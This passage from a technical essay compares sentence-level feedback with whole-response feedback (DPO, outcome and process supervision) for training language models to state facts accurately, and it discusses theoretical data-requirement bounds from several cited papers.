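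DPO does something similar without any explicit deduction. Suppose each response has three sentences, each true with probability one half, and a judge prefers the response with more true sentences and skips ties. A false sentence that appears in one response of each pair will be in the rejected response 73% of the time, so DPO pushes it down on average. In the other 27% of pairs, the sentence is in the preferred response and DPO wrongly pushes it up.

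In longer responses, each sentence has less influence on which response wins. With 20 sentences per response, the false sentence is in the rejected response 57% of the time and in the preferred one 43%. The average push is still in the right direction, but it is less than a third as strong, and telling it from chance takes about ten times as many pairs. With a perfect mask, none of the pushes would go the wrong way. By this calculation, fine-grained feedback needs less training data, and the difference grows with response length.

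Averaging fails if claims don't vary independently. If a model puts the wrong birthplace in every biography of a person, the error appears on both sides of every pair, and the updates for and against it roughly cancel. If the error appears mainly in careful, detailed responses that are otherwise accurate, DPO rewards it in most pairs, and more data of the same kind reinforces it. A verdict on the sentence itself would reveal the error in both cases.

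Responses from one model also tend to resemble one another, which limits how much a developer can learn by sampling more of them. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that if the outcomes of repeated attempts have a correlation of ρ, any number of attempts carries at most as much information as 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand attempts carry no more information than five independent ones.

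A refiner could gain this advantage by writing several drafts and comparing the verdicts on them, though that would take several times the compute. Mistakes also matter more in refinement, because a wrong edit goes straight to the reader, while a wrong training update changes the weights slightly and later examples can reverse it.

### Outcome and process supervision

Reinforcement learning theory has a parallel debate about tasks with many steps. Outcome supervision gives one reward for the whole attempt, and process supervision gives one for each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision needs only moderately more data than process supervision does.

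Let H be the number of steps and r(h) the reward for step h. With outcome supervision, the learner receives only the total, R = r(1) + … + r(H). Jia and colleagues use least squares to estimate step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. The learner then uses these estimates as if they came from process supervision. This is the same idea as the deduction about claims A, B and C.

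They prove that, with n attempts as data, the error in estimating how well a new policy would do is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n)

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing steps. K is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the new policy's steps. It is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a step to how often the data include it. If the new policy takes a step in 40% of its attempts and the data include it in only 10%, the ratio for that step is 4. For a fixed error, the number of attempts needed grows with H³, so doubling the number of steps, H, requires up to eight times as much data. This increase is substantial but polynomial, whereas an exponential data requirement would double with every few extra steps.

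Importantly, C concerns single steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 independent choices, C is 2, but the new policy is over a million times as likely to make all 20. A bound based on whole attempts would contain that larger number.

A learner could overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount and still match the totals. Jia and colleagues show that this cancellation is limited when many attempts pass through the same intermediate state, because different beginnings then combine with different endings and the errors stop cancelling. They prove a similar bound for DPO.

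Some later results sound like flat contradictions. Emadi proves that judging an early step from final outcomes can take exponentially many attempts. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad beginning, and only a share η of the difference survives. To judge a step that is k steps from the end, the learner needs at least about

n = 1 / (η^k × Δ²)

attempts, where Δ² measures how much the good and bad versions of the step differ at first. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps from the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32.

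Both theorems can hold because they make different assumptions. The bound of Jia and colleagues is useful only if C stays moderate, and Emadi notes that C grows exponentially with the number of steps in the blurred process. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that outcome rewards are almost as good as process rewards when coverage is bounded, but that they require exponentially many attempts in another setting. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds an intermediate gap, with feedback on each of n steps reducing the number of attempts by a factor of order n/log n.

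The form of the verdict matters as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) divides an attempt into m segments and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each. The verdict is random, and a higher total reward in the segment makes "yes" more likely. The learner's losses then contain a factor of

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward for one step. If H × r_max is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one segment and 2.7 with ten. When a segment's total is high, "yes" is almost certain, and one bad step hardly changes the odds. The bound that Jia and colleagues prove for DPO has a similar exponential factor, which depends on the range of the total reward. Their cost stays polynomial in the number of steps only if that range doesn't grow with it.

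The guarantee is weaker for language models than it first appears. When a model writes token by token, its state includes all the text so far, so two responses that differ in one early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps is then the same as coverage of whole responses, which can be exponentially worse. Their theorem helps only if the learner can recognise the same claim in different wordings, which the proof does not guarantee.

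Emadi's result, however, depends on a feature of reasoning chains that long factual answers lack: later steps can hide or undo an early mistake, so the final answer may reveal little about it. A wrong birth date in the first sentence of a biography remains in the text the verifier checks, and it lowers the share of true claims as much as an error in the last sentence does. The total is close to a plain sum over claims, the case that suits outcome supervision best.
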